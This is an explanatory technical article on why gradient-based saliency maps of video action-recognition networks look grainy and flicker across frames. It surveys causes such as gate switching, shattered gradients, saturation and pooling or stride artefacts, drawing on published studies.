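# Gradient-based saliency for video networks: why pixel-level maps look like noise across frames

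## What a gradient map of a video clip is

A video recognition network is a neural network that labels a short video, most often with the name of a human action such as biking or floor gymnastics. An attribution map is a picture that shows how important each part of the input is to that label, so that a person can check what the label is based on. The simplest way to make one is to use the gradient, which measures, for each pixel of each frame, how much the network's score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. A single calculation produces the whole map at the full resolution of the video.

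People find these maps hard to use. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) notes that gradient-based methods give fine pixel-level detail, but that it is often difficult to see what the detail means. On video, the bright pixels also shift between frames in which the scene has hardly changed. Neither problem shows that the maps are wrong, since a map can look like noise and still describe the network correctly. A tidy map can also misdescribe the network, so a map's faithfulness, the usual name for how well it reflects what the network's output depends on, needs evidence separate from its readability.

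### The clip and its class score

Most video networks take as input a clip, a short stack of frames, often 16 or 32, rather than a whole video. A clip X is an array of T × H × W × 3 numbers, where T is the number of frames, H and W are their height and width, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Papers order the axes differently, but the order doesn't matter here. *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared networks on clips of 8 and 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels. A 16-frame clip of that size contains 602,112 numbers, and the gradient map has one entry for each of them.

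These networks average their final features over all positions in space and time, then pass the result through one linear layer, which outputs one number per class. For Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips that covers 400 human actions, the output is 400 numbers. The number for the class of interest is the class score, S, which is computed for the whole clip rather than for each frame. To label a longer video, Tran and colleagues ran the network on ten clips spread evenly over it and averaged the predictions, so a video labeled this way has ten gradient maps, one per clip.

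S is the score before softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers, also uses the score. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The paper gives this reason for a related technique, which generates a typical image of a class, but it applies to gradient maps too.

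### How video networks mix frames

The simplest design does not mix frames. One of the baselines in Tran and colleagues' comparison applies the same image network to each frame separately and averages at the end. S is then the mean of the per-frame scores, so the gradient at frame 5 depends only on frame 5, and the clip's map is a sequence of separate image maps. Each design below breaks that independence in a different way.

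A 3D convolutional network slides small blocks over height, width and time, whereas an image network slides small square filters over height and width only. In R3D, built by Tran and colleagues, each block spans three frames, and stacking layers widens the span. *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) presents I3D, which inflates an image network by copying each N × N filter N times along the time axis and dividing the copies by N. A video made of one repeated picture then produces the same output as the picture did in the image network. Late features in I3D can draw on 99 frames, more than the 64 in a training clip.

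R(2+1)D, also from Tran and colleagues, splits each 3D convolution into a spatial filter followed by a temporal one, with an extra rectifier (ReLU) between them. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The extra ReLUs double the number of rectifying steps in the network for about the same number of weights.

**Shifted features.** Lin, Gan and Han (2018), in *TSM*, kept the image network and its amount of computation. Inside each block of layers, they shift one eighth of the feature channels forward by one frame and another eighth back by one frame, so the next spatial filter combines information from three neighbouring frames. Each shift extends the temporal reach by two frames. The network still produces one output per frame and averages these outputs to make its prediction.

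*Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (2014) describes a network that turns each frame into a feature vector and feeds the vectors, in order, to an LSTM, a recurrent unit with a memory state. The state at step t depends on frame t and on the state at step t − 1, so frame 1 can influence the output at frame 16 only through the fifteen state updates in between.

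*Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduces TimeSformer, a transformer with no convolutions. The model cuts frames into patches and turns each patch's features into a weighted mix of other patches' features, with weights that depend on the content. In the variant that worked best, each block applies attention across time and attention within the frame separately. One attention step can link the first frame to the last.

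**State-space models.** Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoMamba*, also cut each frame into patches, of 16 × 16 pixels, but line them up in a single sequence, frame after frame. A hidden state h runs along the sequence by the rule h_k = A h_{k−1} + B x_k, where x_k is the k-th patch, and the output at that point is C h_k. The network computes B, C and the step size that sets A from the input itself, and it scans the sequence both forwards and backwards. A clip of 16 frames at 224 × 224 pixels makes 3,136 patches. (Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VideoMamba*, published a different state-space network under the same name a few months later.)

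### The derivative

The gradient map G is the derivative of the class score with respect to the input, G = ∂S/∂X. It has the same shape as the clip. For example, the entry for the green value at row 40, column 60 of frame 7 is the slope of S as that value changes and all the others stay fixed. If the entry is 0.03, raising the value by 0.1 should raise S by about 0.003.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate this with a linear classifier. If S were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would state the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it:

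S(X + δ) ≈ S(X) + Σ G · δ

Here δ is a small change to the clip, and the sum runs over all its entries. The gradient's entries are the weights in this local approximation. Large entries mark the pixels where a small change moves the score most.

Backpropagation computes all 602,112 slopes in a single backward pass, whereas nudging the numbers one at a time would mean rerunning the network after each nudge. A network is a chain of layers, so by the chain rule its derivative is the product of the layers' derivatives. Backpropagation starts at S and works back towards the pixels, multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn. For a convolution, this means convolving the incoming gradient with the flipped filter. A 3D filter extends in time, so gradient that arrives at one moment spreads to the neighbouring frames. A rectifier passes the gradient if the unit's input was positive and blocks it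 otherwise. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, sends all the gradient to the position that held that value.

Apart from rounding, then, each entry is exactly the slope of S with respect to one pixel value, so the grain does not come from faulty arithmetic. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) leave open whether the seemingly random scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or whether the raw gradient is a poor measure of importance.

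There is good reason to suspect the second, because someone who asks whether the gymnast mattered usually wants to know what would happen to S without the gymnast. Occlusion tests this directly by covering the region, running the network again, and measuring how far S falls. Uchiyama and colleagues use the gradient to estimate that fall. If X′ is the clip with a region covered, the linear approximation of the fall in S is Σ G · (X − X′), summed over the covered pixels. This shortcut replaces many runs of the network with one forward and one backward pass, but they note that it assumes covering the region changes the input only a little. That assumption is plausible for a small patch but much less so for a person in sixteen frames.

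Smilkov and colleagues point to saturation as one reason the gradient may not reflect importance. Suppose S rises with the brightness of a patch up to half brightness, then stays level. When the patch is at full brightness, the gradient is zero and the map is dark there, even though blacking out the patch would reverse the entire rise in S.

### From derivatives to a picture

G has three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a grey image has only one brightness per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each number and kept the largest of the three. A pixel with derivatives 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05. Applied to a video clip, this method gives T grey images, one per frame.

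Dropping the gradient's sign is optional. Smilkov and colleagues found that signed maps make sense for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, while absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They reasoned that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign, though both are balls. But taking the absolute value also loses information, because positive and negative entries within a region partly cancel in the occlusion formula above, and readers can't recover that cancellation from the displayed map.

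The program then rescales the values to the range from 0 to 1. A few pixels typically have gradients far above the rest, so dividing by the largest can leave the picture almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which sets about 2,000 positions to full brightness in a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 pixels. The program can calculate the maximum or the cap over the whole clip or separately for each frame, but doing it per frame makes brightness incomparable between frames and can add flicker. Finally, the program colours the values and lays them, half transparent, over the frames.

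Some methods also multiply the map by the input before display. The result looks sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the picture, because an edge in the frame can appear in the product even where the map has none. Pixels with value zero are also always zero in the product, whatever their gradient. Published maps may also be processed in other ways. Simonyan and colleagues' examples are each an average of ten maps, computed from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

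*Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) shows consecutive frames of a gymnast from UCF101, a standard set of action videos, above their maps from Integrated Gradients. This method is closely related to the plain gradient, but adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input (a reference clip standing for absent information) to the real clip. The maps show sparse, scattered pixels that line up poorly with the boxes annotators drew round the gymnast. Lin and colleagues report that plain gradients look similar. Their supplement includes plain gradients for a clip of a girl on a bicycle and describes them as noisy and hard to interpret.

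A more exact way to describe a "noisy" map is by its frequency, which is how quickly its values vary from pixel to pixel (spatial frequency) or from frame to frame (temporal frequency). Scattered single pixels mean high spatial frequency, and flicker means high temporal frequency. The display steps can change the frequency. For example, a map whose entries alternate between +1 and −1 has the highest possible spatial frequency, but taking its absolute value produces a uniform grey image. Any statement about the frequency of a gradient map should therefore specify whether it refers to the signed values or the displayed image.

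### Two kinds of inconsistency

Temporal consistency means that an attribution map agrees with itself on the same scene content in neighbouring frames. It can fail in two places.

The slices of the map can be inconsistent within a single clip. In the map, the gymnast's arm is bright in frame 7, dark in frame 8 and bright in frame 9. Measuring this inconsistency requires tracking the arm, because comparing the same pixel position across slices would count the arm's movement as inconsistency.

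The same frame can receive different maps in overlapping clips. The 2014 recurrent-network paper tested on clips of 16 frames taken every 8 frames, so the first clip holds frames 1 to 16 and the second holds frames 9 to 24. Frame 12 is the twelfth frame of the first clip and the fourth of the second. If the window instead slides one frame at a time, most frames receive 16 maps each. The pixels of frame 12 are identical in both clips, so its maps can be compared without tracking, and any difference between them must come from the other frames or from the frame's position in the clip. In the baseline that never mixes frames, the two maps of frame 12 are identical, but the maps of frames 12 and 13 can still differ a great deal.

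Even a map that is steady across frames can be hard to interpret. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) note in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that when a map plays as a video, it is difficult to tell whether a region is bright because of how it looks or how it moves. Lin and colleagues want explanations to follow the moving target, but they grant that a network may not depend on the target in every frame, for instance after a change of shot. For such a clip, a map that stays on the target throughout would be easier to read but less faithful to the network.

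## Why the gradient map of a single frame is grainy

Gradient maps of single photographs are grainy too, so motion can't be the whole cause. Researchers have looked for the other causes mainly in image networks, and most of the experiments below used still pictures. One used a toy network whose input is a single number, and the only evidence from video is Lin and colleagues' gymnast maps. The algebra also applies to video, since a 3D convolutional network also alternates weighted sums with rectifiers. But none of these experiments shows how much grain each cause adds to the map of a clip.

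There are four current explanations for the grain. The slope of S may jump erratically between almost identical inputs. Important pixels may have small slopes because S has saturated. The scattered pixels may really matter to the network. The network's rectifiers may let irrelevant features through, so that the pixels of those features receive gradient. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the question is still open. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, consider it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of a model or comes from the limits of the method.

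### Gates

The gate of a rectifier is its on-off state: on (1) if the unit's input is positive, off (0) otherwise. Let x be the list of all pixel values. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then sets the negative results to zero, which is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D with the gates on its diagonal. For a network with L such layers and final weights w,

S = wᵀ D_L W_L ⋯ D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x

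G = W_1ᵀ D_1 W_2ᵀ D_2 ⋯ W_Lᵀ D_L w

Real layers also add constants, which affect when the gates switch but don't appear in G. Training fixes the weight matrices, while the gate matrices depend on the input. As long as no gate switches, G stays constant and S is a linear function of the pixels. When a unit's input crosses zero, one diagonal entry of a gate matrix changes between 0 and 1, and G jumps. S does not jump, because the unit's output is zero at the crossing.

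Even with only two pixels, a small change in brightness can reverse the gradient. The score S = |x1 − x2| is the sum of two rectifiers, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Only the first is active at (0.50, 0.49), where the gradient is (+1, −1), and only the second is active at (0.49, 0.50), where the gradient is (−1, +1). The score is 0.01 at both points, and each pixel changes by less than three steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, but every entry of the map changes sign. The usual display would not show this change because it uses absolute values, which are (1, 1) at both points. If the network contained only ReLU(x1 − x2), the displayed map would go from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

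This example compares two inputs, whereas grain is variation between neighbouring pixels of one map. Gates can produce that as well. Suppose S adds up every rise in brightness from left to right along a row of pixels, with one rectifier for each neighbouring pair. A rectifier that is on adds +1 to the gradient of its right-hand pixel and −1 to that of its left-hand pixel. Take a row that looks like plain grey:

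| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

If all five rectifiers were on, their contributions would cancel everywhere except at the two ends of the row. Tiny variations in the grey switch some of them off, which produces speckle. This speckle is as strong as the response to a real edge. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 would give the same −1 and +1 as a small rise, even though the jump would add 0.8 to the score and each small rise adds only 0.01.

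Transformers usually have a smoothed version of the rectifier, so their gradients change quickly where a rectifier network's would jump.

### Slopes that change under an invisible difference

Smilkov and colleagues proposed that much of the grain is meaningless local variation in the gradient. To illustrate this, they added a very small amount of random noise to an image and moved in gradual steps from the original to the noisy version. A person can't tell the two versions apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry in the map.

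The plot covers one pixel of one image in one random direction, and Smilkov and colleagues call the explanation a conjecture. Their other evidence is that their SmoothGrad method, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gives a cleaner-looking map. They grant that this might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Averaging helped most when the object stood on a uniform background. That fits the grey row above, where the brightness differences are so small that very little noise can switch a gate, but they did not test whether this is the reason.

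### Shattered gradients

Depth makes the jumps worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) computed the slope of a network at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The network takes one number and returns one number, with 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With one hidden layer, the slope is the sum of the weights of the rectifiers that are on. A small step in the input switches only a few of them, so the slope changes like a random walk and nearby inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated, and a plot of them looked like white noise.

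A path connects an input to the output through one unit in each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The gradient for an input is the sum of the weights of all paths from that input whose units are all on. Switching one unit on or off therefore adds or removes every path through it whose other units are on, which makes the gradient map grainy.

Suppose two inputs each turn on half of the N units in each of the L layers, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Each input then has (N/2)^L active paths, and the two share (N/4)^L of them. Under the standard random initialization, different paths have uncorrelated weights, and each path's weight has variance (2/N)^L. Each input's gradient therefore has variance (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1. The covariance between the two gradients is (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L, so their correlation is also 1/2^L and halves with each added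 layer.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay because the gradient can bypass the gates. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L. Combining skip connections with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and spread, slows the decay much further. So does multiplying what each layer adds to the skip connection by a factor β below 1.

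| Untrained network | Correlation between gradients | 10 layers | 100 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skip connections | 1/2^L | 0.001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)^L | 0.06 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 0.1 | roughly 1/(β√L) for large L | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| Highway network, scaled to its depth | (1 − 1/(2L))^L | 0.60 | 0.61 |

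The numbers for batch normalization come from the exact products in the proof because the short formulas are only approximate. A highway network mixes each layer's input with new features in fixed proportions. Its correlation stays near 0.6 at any depth if the share of new features shrinks as the network gets deeper, but each layer then changes its input less.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured how closely the gradients for a batch of images resembled a set of random vectors. As depth increased, the resemblance grew much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them.

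This theory doesn't carry over directly to saliency maps, because it describes untrained networks and assumes two quite different inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, and near-copies share far more gates than different inputs do. If two inputs share a fraction q of their active units in every layer, the same path count gives a correlation of q^L. In 50 layers without skip connections, that is 0.6 for q = 0.99 but only 0.005 for q = 0.9. So a deep network can have stable gradients between near-copies, but switching a modest number of gates per layer is enough to make the gradients almost uncorrelated.

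The third obstacle is that the theorem compares the gradients of two inputs, and says nothing directly about two pixels of one map. Balduzzi and colleagues do not make that connection, but it follows for a convolutional network that moves its filters one pixel at a time and averages over all positions at the end. Apart from effects at the borders, shifting the picture one pixel to the right leaves S unchanged and shifts the gradient map one pixel to the right. Two neighbouring entries of one map are therefore the same as the entries at a single position in two maps, one for the picture and one for its shifted copy. If the shift switches many gates, those two maps are nearly unrelated and so are the neighbouring pixels. (Networks that skip positions satisfy this only approximately, and the skipping leaves checkerboard patterns of its own.)

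### How differentiation exaggerates fast variation

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, trace the noise to the act of differentiating. Their argument concerns response frequency, which is how quickly the network's output varies as the value of a pixel changes. (They analyse the logarithm of the class probability, but the argument is the same for S.)

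With everything else fixed, we can write S as a function of one pixel's value v and break that function into waves. A wave with frequency ω and height a has the form a sin(2πωv), and its derivative is 2πωa cos(2πωv). Differentiation multiplies the height of every wave by 2πω, so fast waves grow more than slow ones. For example, if S contains a slow wave with height 1 and frequency 1, and a ripple with height 0.02 and frequency 100, the ripple has hardly any effect on the score. But in the derivative, the slow wave has height 2π and the ripple has height 4π, so the sign and size of the gradient depend mainly on the ripple.

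If a function has Fourier transform Ŝ(ω), its derivative has the transform i2πωŜ(ω). Squaring the gradient, as some methods do, weights the power at each frequency by 4π²ω². In signal processing, an operation that amplifies fast variation more than slow variation is called a high-pass filter. Mehrpanah and colleagues give this as a reason why plain gradient maps look scattered and noisy.

Gate switching is one source of fast waves, because the curve of S has a corner where a gate switches, and a sharp corner contains waves of every frequency. The high-pass argument and the gate argument therefore partly overlap. Neither gives the size of the ripples in a trained network, which has to be measured.

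Response frequency is easy to confuse with map frequency, the speed at which the values of a map vary from pixel to pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that theirs is a frequency in pixel value and should not be read as the frequency of a pattern across the picture. Two extreme cases show that either can be high without the other:

- If S is a rapid wave in the average brightness of the whole picture, the response frequency is high. But every pixel has the same derivative, so the map is completely flat.
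- If S is a weighted sum of the pixels with random weights, S is a straight line in every pixel and has no ripples at all. The map is pure noise, because it shows the weights.

The high-pass argument explains why individual slopes are unreliable guides to larger changes. It explains the grain only if the ripples of neighbouring pixels are out of phase. Mehrpanah and colleagues do report that, in two image classifiers (one convolutional and one transformer), fine detail in the picture tends to go with high response frequency.

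The random weighted sum has a very grainy map even though it has no gates, so gates can't explain all grain. Its gradient is the same for every input, so averaging over nearby inputs would not change the map. Some grain in real networks may also come from rough weights rather than gates.

### Saturation

In a ReLU network, saturation happens when a ReLU's input falls to zero or below, so that its output stays at zero. The earlier example, a patch whose brightness v stops affecting the score S halfway up, can be written as S = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − v). The ReLU outputs zero once v reaches 0.5, and the slope of S is zero from there on.

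Saturation explains dark pixels on the object better than bright pixels in the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a reason informative features may not show up. It could still make the background look worse, because the display program scales the map to its largest values, or to a cap near them. If saturation dims the gymnast, the same weak gradients on the gym wall appear brighter.

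Saturation seems to be at most part of the cause of the grain on video. If it were the main cause, Integrated Gradients maps should be much cleaner, because the method's path from the baseline input includes the stretch where S was still rising. The Integrated Gradients maps of the gymnast that Lin and colleagues published are still sparse and scattered.

### Do the scattered pixels matter to the network?

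The remaining two explanations differ on the bright pixels in the background. One is that the network uses them, so the noise is informative and removing it would make the map less faithful. The other is that they belong to features that have little to do with the decision.

Kim and colleagues tested this by giving a network pixels that it could not use. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. The patch contains no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps were nonzero inside the patch all the same, consistently across the test images. (They looked only at the inner 8 × 8 pixels, because the first filters are 3 × 3 and overlap the picture at the patch's edge.)

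A later version of the experiment measured the total attribution inside the patch for several methods. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients still assigned a non-trivial amount to it. This is evidence that jumping slopes and saturation are not the only causes, since the two methods are meant to reduce those problems.

Whether gradient maps can be untruthful, as Kim and colleagues conclude, depends on what the maps are supposed to represent. The gradient is the exact slope of S, so S does change slightly when a pixel in the patch changes. In the later version, every image had the same patch, so training does little to make the network insensitive to changes in it. The experiment shows that a network can be sensitive to pixels that are useless for the task, but not that the gradient measures this sensitivity incorrectly. Kim and colleagues also say that not all noise in the maps comes from irrelevant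 features.

One experiment tested whether bright pixels in the gradient map carry more information about the class than others. The pixels of CIFAR-10 images were ranked by their gradient, and the highest-ranked 10% to 90% were replaced with a constant. A network was then retrained on the altered images and its accuracy measured. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.5568 for the gradient ranking and 0.5562 for random removal, so the gradient did no better than chance.

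That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scattered pixels are crucial, but the test has weaknesses. A retrained network can learn to use whatever pixels are left, so its accuracy does not show what the original network depended on. Kim and colleagues also thresholded the competing methods' maps to make them as sparse as their own maps, which may have discarded part of the gradient's ranking of pixels.

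### Irrelevant features that pass the gates

Kim and colleagues argue that irrelevant pixels receive gradient because ordinary networks do little to filter out irrelevant features. In a rectifier network, a pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit connected to it. If the network filtered out irrelevant features during the forward pass, the units carrying them would be inactive, and no gradient could flow back to the corresponding pixels.

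To test this, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. They then blanked out feature values inside the network, either on the object or on the background, using 50 random orders. After each step they measured the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Blanking out object features reduced the margin more than blanking out background features, so the decision depended more on the object.

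The other half of the argument is that background features get through the gates about as often as object features. The evidence for this is only visual. Kim and colleagues inspected the feature maps of a few images, saw no clear difference, and left counting the active units to later work. The margin experiment shows only that background features matter less, not that they are irrelevant. If a network recognizes ships partly by the water around them, some background features may get through because they help with recognition.

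They then traced the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a deep network trained on ImageNet, to find where the noise enters. Near the output, a plain background had relatively small gradients. The noise grew at each layer on the way back, and in the final map the background looked as if it mattered. They attribute this to backpropagation multiplying by one layer after another, which makes small values grow exponentially. This explanation can't be complete, because the same multiplications also act on the object's gradient, and the background's gradient has to grow faster than the object's for the background to become more visible. Their proposed remedy, Rectified Gradient, cuts off low-importance units at every layer during the backward pass.

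### Networks with cleaner gradients

The grain depends partly on how the network was trained, so taking a gradient is not its only cause. Adversarial training finds the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compared networks trained this way with ordinary ones of the same design on three image collections. The maps of the adversarially trained networks were much sparser and followed the outlines of objects, while the ordinary networks' maps were noisier.

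Most of the maps they show are SmoothGrad maps, each the average of the gradient maps for 100 noisy copies of the input. They drew the same conclusion from the plain gradients in the appendix. Averaging should remove most of the variation that comes from gates switching between near-copies, so the noise that remains in the ordinary networks' maps probably reflects more stable properties of those networks.

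Adversarial training should reduce the grain because it penalizes the total size of the gradient. If an attacker may change every pixel value by at most ε, the most damaging small change raises the training loss by about ε Σ|g|, where g is the gradient of the loss and the sum runs over all pixel values. Weak sensitivities scattered across the background add to this sum just as sensitivity to the object does, so training suppresses them unless they improve classification enough to offset the penalty. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, though the effect was milder.

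The cleaner maps come with a loss of accuracy. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, the ordinary network classified 83.3% of test images correctly, while networks trained against increasingly strong attacks scored from 79.1% down to 66.4%. Zhang and Zhu checked whether a weaker network would behave the same way by including one that they had deliberately undertrained, with 69.0% accuracy. They then repainted the test images in other styles, which changes the texture but keeps the shapes. Of the images that each network had originally classified correctly, the network trained against the strongest attacks still recognized 19.8%, the ordinary network 16.8% and the undertrained one 9.8%. Lower accuracy alone therefore does not explain why networks trained against attacks rely more on shape.

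These results give some support to the idea that part of the grain accurately reflects what the network is sensitive to. An ordinary network relies more on texture, which consists of fine local detail, so an accurate map of its sensitivities should be finely detailed too. A method that smooths the grain away may therefore hide something real. Retraining the network avoids that problem, but the clean map describes the retrained network and can't explain the original network's decisions.

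## How pooling and striding leave patterns in space and time

Recognition networks shrink their feature maps as they get deeper, for instance from 112 × 112 positions to 7 × 7. This downsampling reduces computation and lets late units respond to a large part of the picture. Backpropagation runs through the same layers in reverse, so it spreads the gradient from a few positions over many, usually unevenly. This unevenness adds fine patterns to the saliency map, on top of those from gates and rough weights.

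### How the gradient spreads

Max-pooling passes all the gradient in each window, usually 2 × 2 positions, to the largest value. In a window with 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the output is 0.9, and a small change in any of the other values doesn't affect it, so they receive no gradient. Average-pooling outputs the mean of the four values, so each position receives a quarter of the gradient.

A convolution can also shrink the map if its stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, is greater than one. With stride 2, a filter three pixels wide is centred on pixels 1, 3, 5 and so on. It covers pixel 3 once, with its middle weight, and pixel 4 twice, first with its right-hand weight and then with its left-hand weight. During backpropagation, each pixel receives the sum of the incoming gradients times the weights that covered it, so pixels 3 and 4 generally receive different amounts.

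The table shows the gradient that several layers pass back to each pixel in a row when every output receives a gradient of 1. The row continues beyond both ends of the section shown.

| Layer | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-pooling, width 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max-pooling, width 2, on the values 3, 5, 4, 1, 2, 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
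| Convolution, width 3, stride 2, weights (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Convolution, width 2, stride 2, weights (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Convolution, width 1, stride 2, weight 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern 1, 2, 1, 2 occurs because filter positions overlap unevenly when the stride doesn't divide the filter's width. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, studied this mainly in networks that generate images, because those networks often enlarge a picture with the same operation that backpropagation applies to a convolution. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times, which produces a checkerboard.

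A width that the stride divides makes the counts equal, but the weights can still differ. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, which moves two pixels at a time over a blank 16 × 16 image. The filter covers every pixel exactly once, yet the gradient is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and +1 at the other three. (Taking absolute values would hide this particular pattern, but not one made by weights of 1 and 0.5.)

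A filter one pixel wide is the extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that the common image classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain 1 × 1 convolutions with stride 2. Such a layer uses only a quarter of its input positions, on a fixed grid. The other positions can receive gradient only through other paths in the network.

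Each downsampling step adds its own pattern. Layers closer to the input enlarge the patterns from deeper layers, so the final map can contain patterns at several scales. Convolutions with stride 1 between these steps partly smooth the patterns out.

Strided convolutions leave a pattern at fixed positions on the pixel grid, whatever the picture shows. Odena and colleagues illustrate this with DeepDream, a program that uses gradients to alter an image until it strongly activates a network's features. The artefacts were severe when the program always applied the network at the same position, and weaker when it shifted the position at every step. Odena and colleagues believe that max-pooling causes some of the artefacts, which were fine-grained but less regular. This is consistent with the table, where the pattern from max-pooling depends on the values in the picture.

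### Measuring the fine detail

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much high-frequency content the maps of image classifiers contain. A Fourier transform splits a map into waves of different frequencies and directions. They averaged the heights of these waves over all directions at each frequency, and then over 1,000 images. They call the resulting curve of height against frequency the Fourier signature. They then fitted a straight line to the curve and took its slope, the power/frequency slope. The more steeply negative the slope, the less fine detail the maps contain. Both measures concern map frequency, not the response frequency in Mehrpanah and colleagues' argument.

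Maps from gradient-based methods had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that alter the image and rerun the network. To find the source of this power, Muzellec and colleagues calculated the slope of the gradient's power spectrum at every layer of a ResNet50, from output to input. The slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed fairly stable within each block. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly lowered the slope, meaning the gradient had less fine detail.

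The ResNet50 result does not isolate the effect of max-pooling, because the altered network also had average-pooling in place of its strided convolutions. The jumps are also hard to interpret. Feature maps change size between blocks, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes are comparable only within a block, so part of each jump may come from the change in size. Comparing the two networks at the same layer avoids this problem.

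Muzellec and colleagues' results for VGG16, an older classifier that shrinks its maps only by max-pooling, are easier to interpret. The convolutions smoothed the gradient within each block, but its high-frequency power rose again at the next max-pooling step. With average-pooling, the gradient had even less high-frequency power after pooling than after the convolutions. They also varied the stride of the max-pooling. A stride of 1, which makes the windows overlap and keeps the map the same size, reduced the high-frequency content. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. Max-pooling therefore seems to add less high-frequency content when each position belongs to several windows and can be the maximum in any of them.

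Herdt and colleagues estimated how much of the variation comes from strided convolutions. At each one, they shifted the backpropagated gradient by zero or one pixel horizontally and vertically, then averaged the four copies so that every position received gradient through every weight. With maps rescaled to a common strength, this reduced total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, by an average of 19.5% across four networks. Two other ways of evening out the gradient, which also change the forward pass, reduced it by 12.6% and 21.8%.

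Most of the variation therefore remained. Some of it would be legitimate, since total variation also counts real edges. These figures are for maps of hidden layers, and the share in a pixel-level map could be different. In the examples from ResNet34, the hidden layers had strong checkerboards while the pixel-level maps looked smooth even without the correction. (The examples used DeepLift, which compares the input with a baseline input instead of taking the plain gradient.)

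### Whether the fine detail is informative

If high-frequency content in the gradient were pure noise, removing it should hardly affect how well the gradient predicts changes in S when the image changes. Muzellec and colleagues tested this by applying a low-pass filter, which removes fast variation, to the gradient and comparing its prediction errors with those of the full gradient. The errors stayed close, even with strong filtering. Shuffled gradients, random noise and a gradient of all zeros did much worse. The zeros are an important control because, if they had done equally well, the gradient would have contributed nothing to the predictions.

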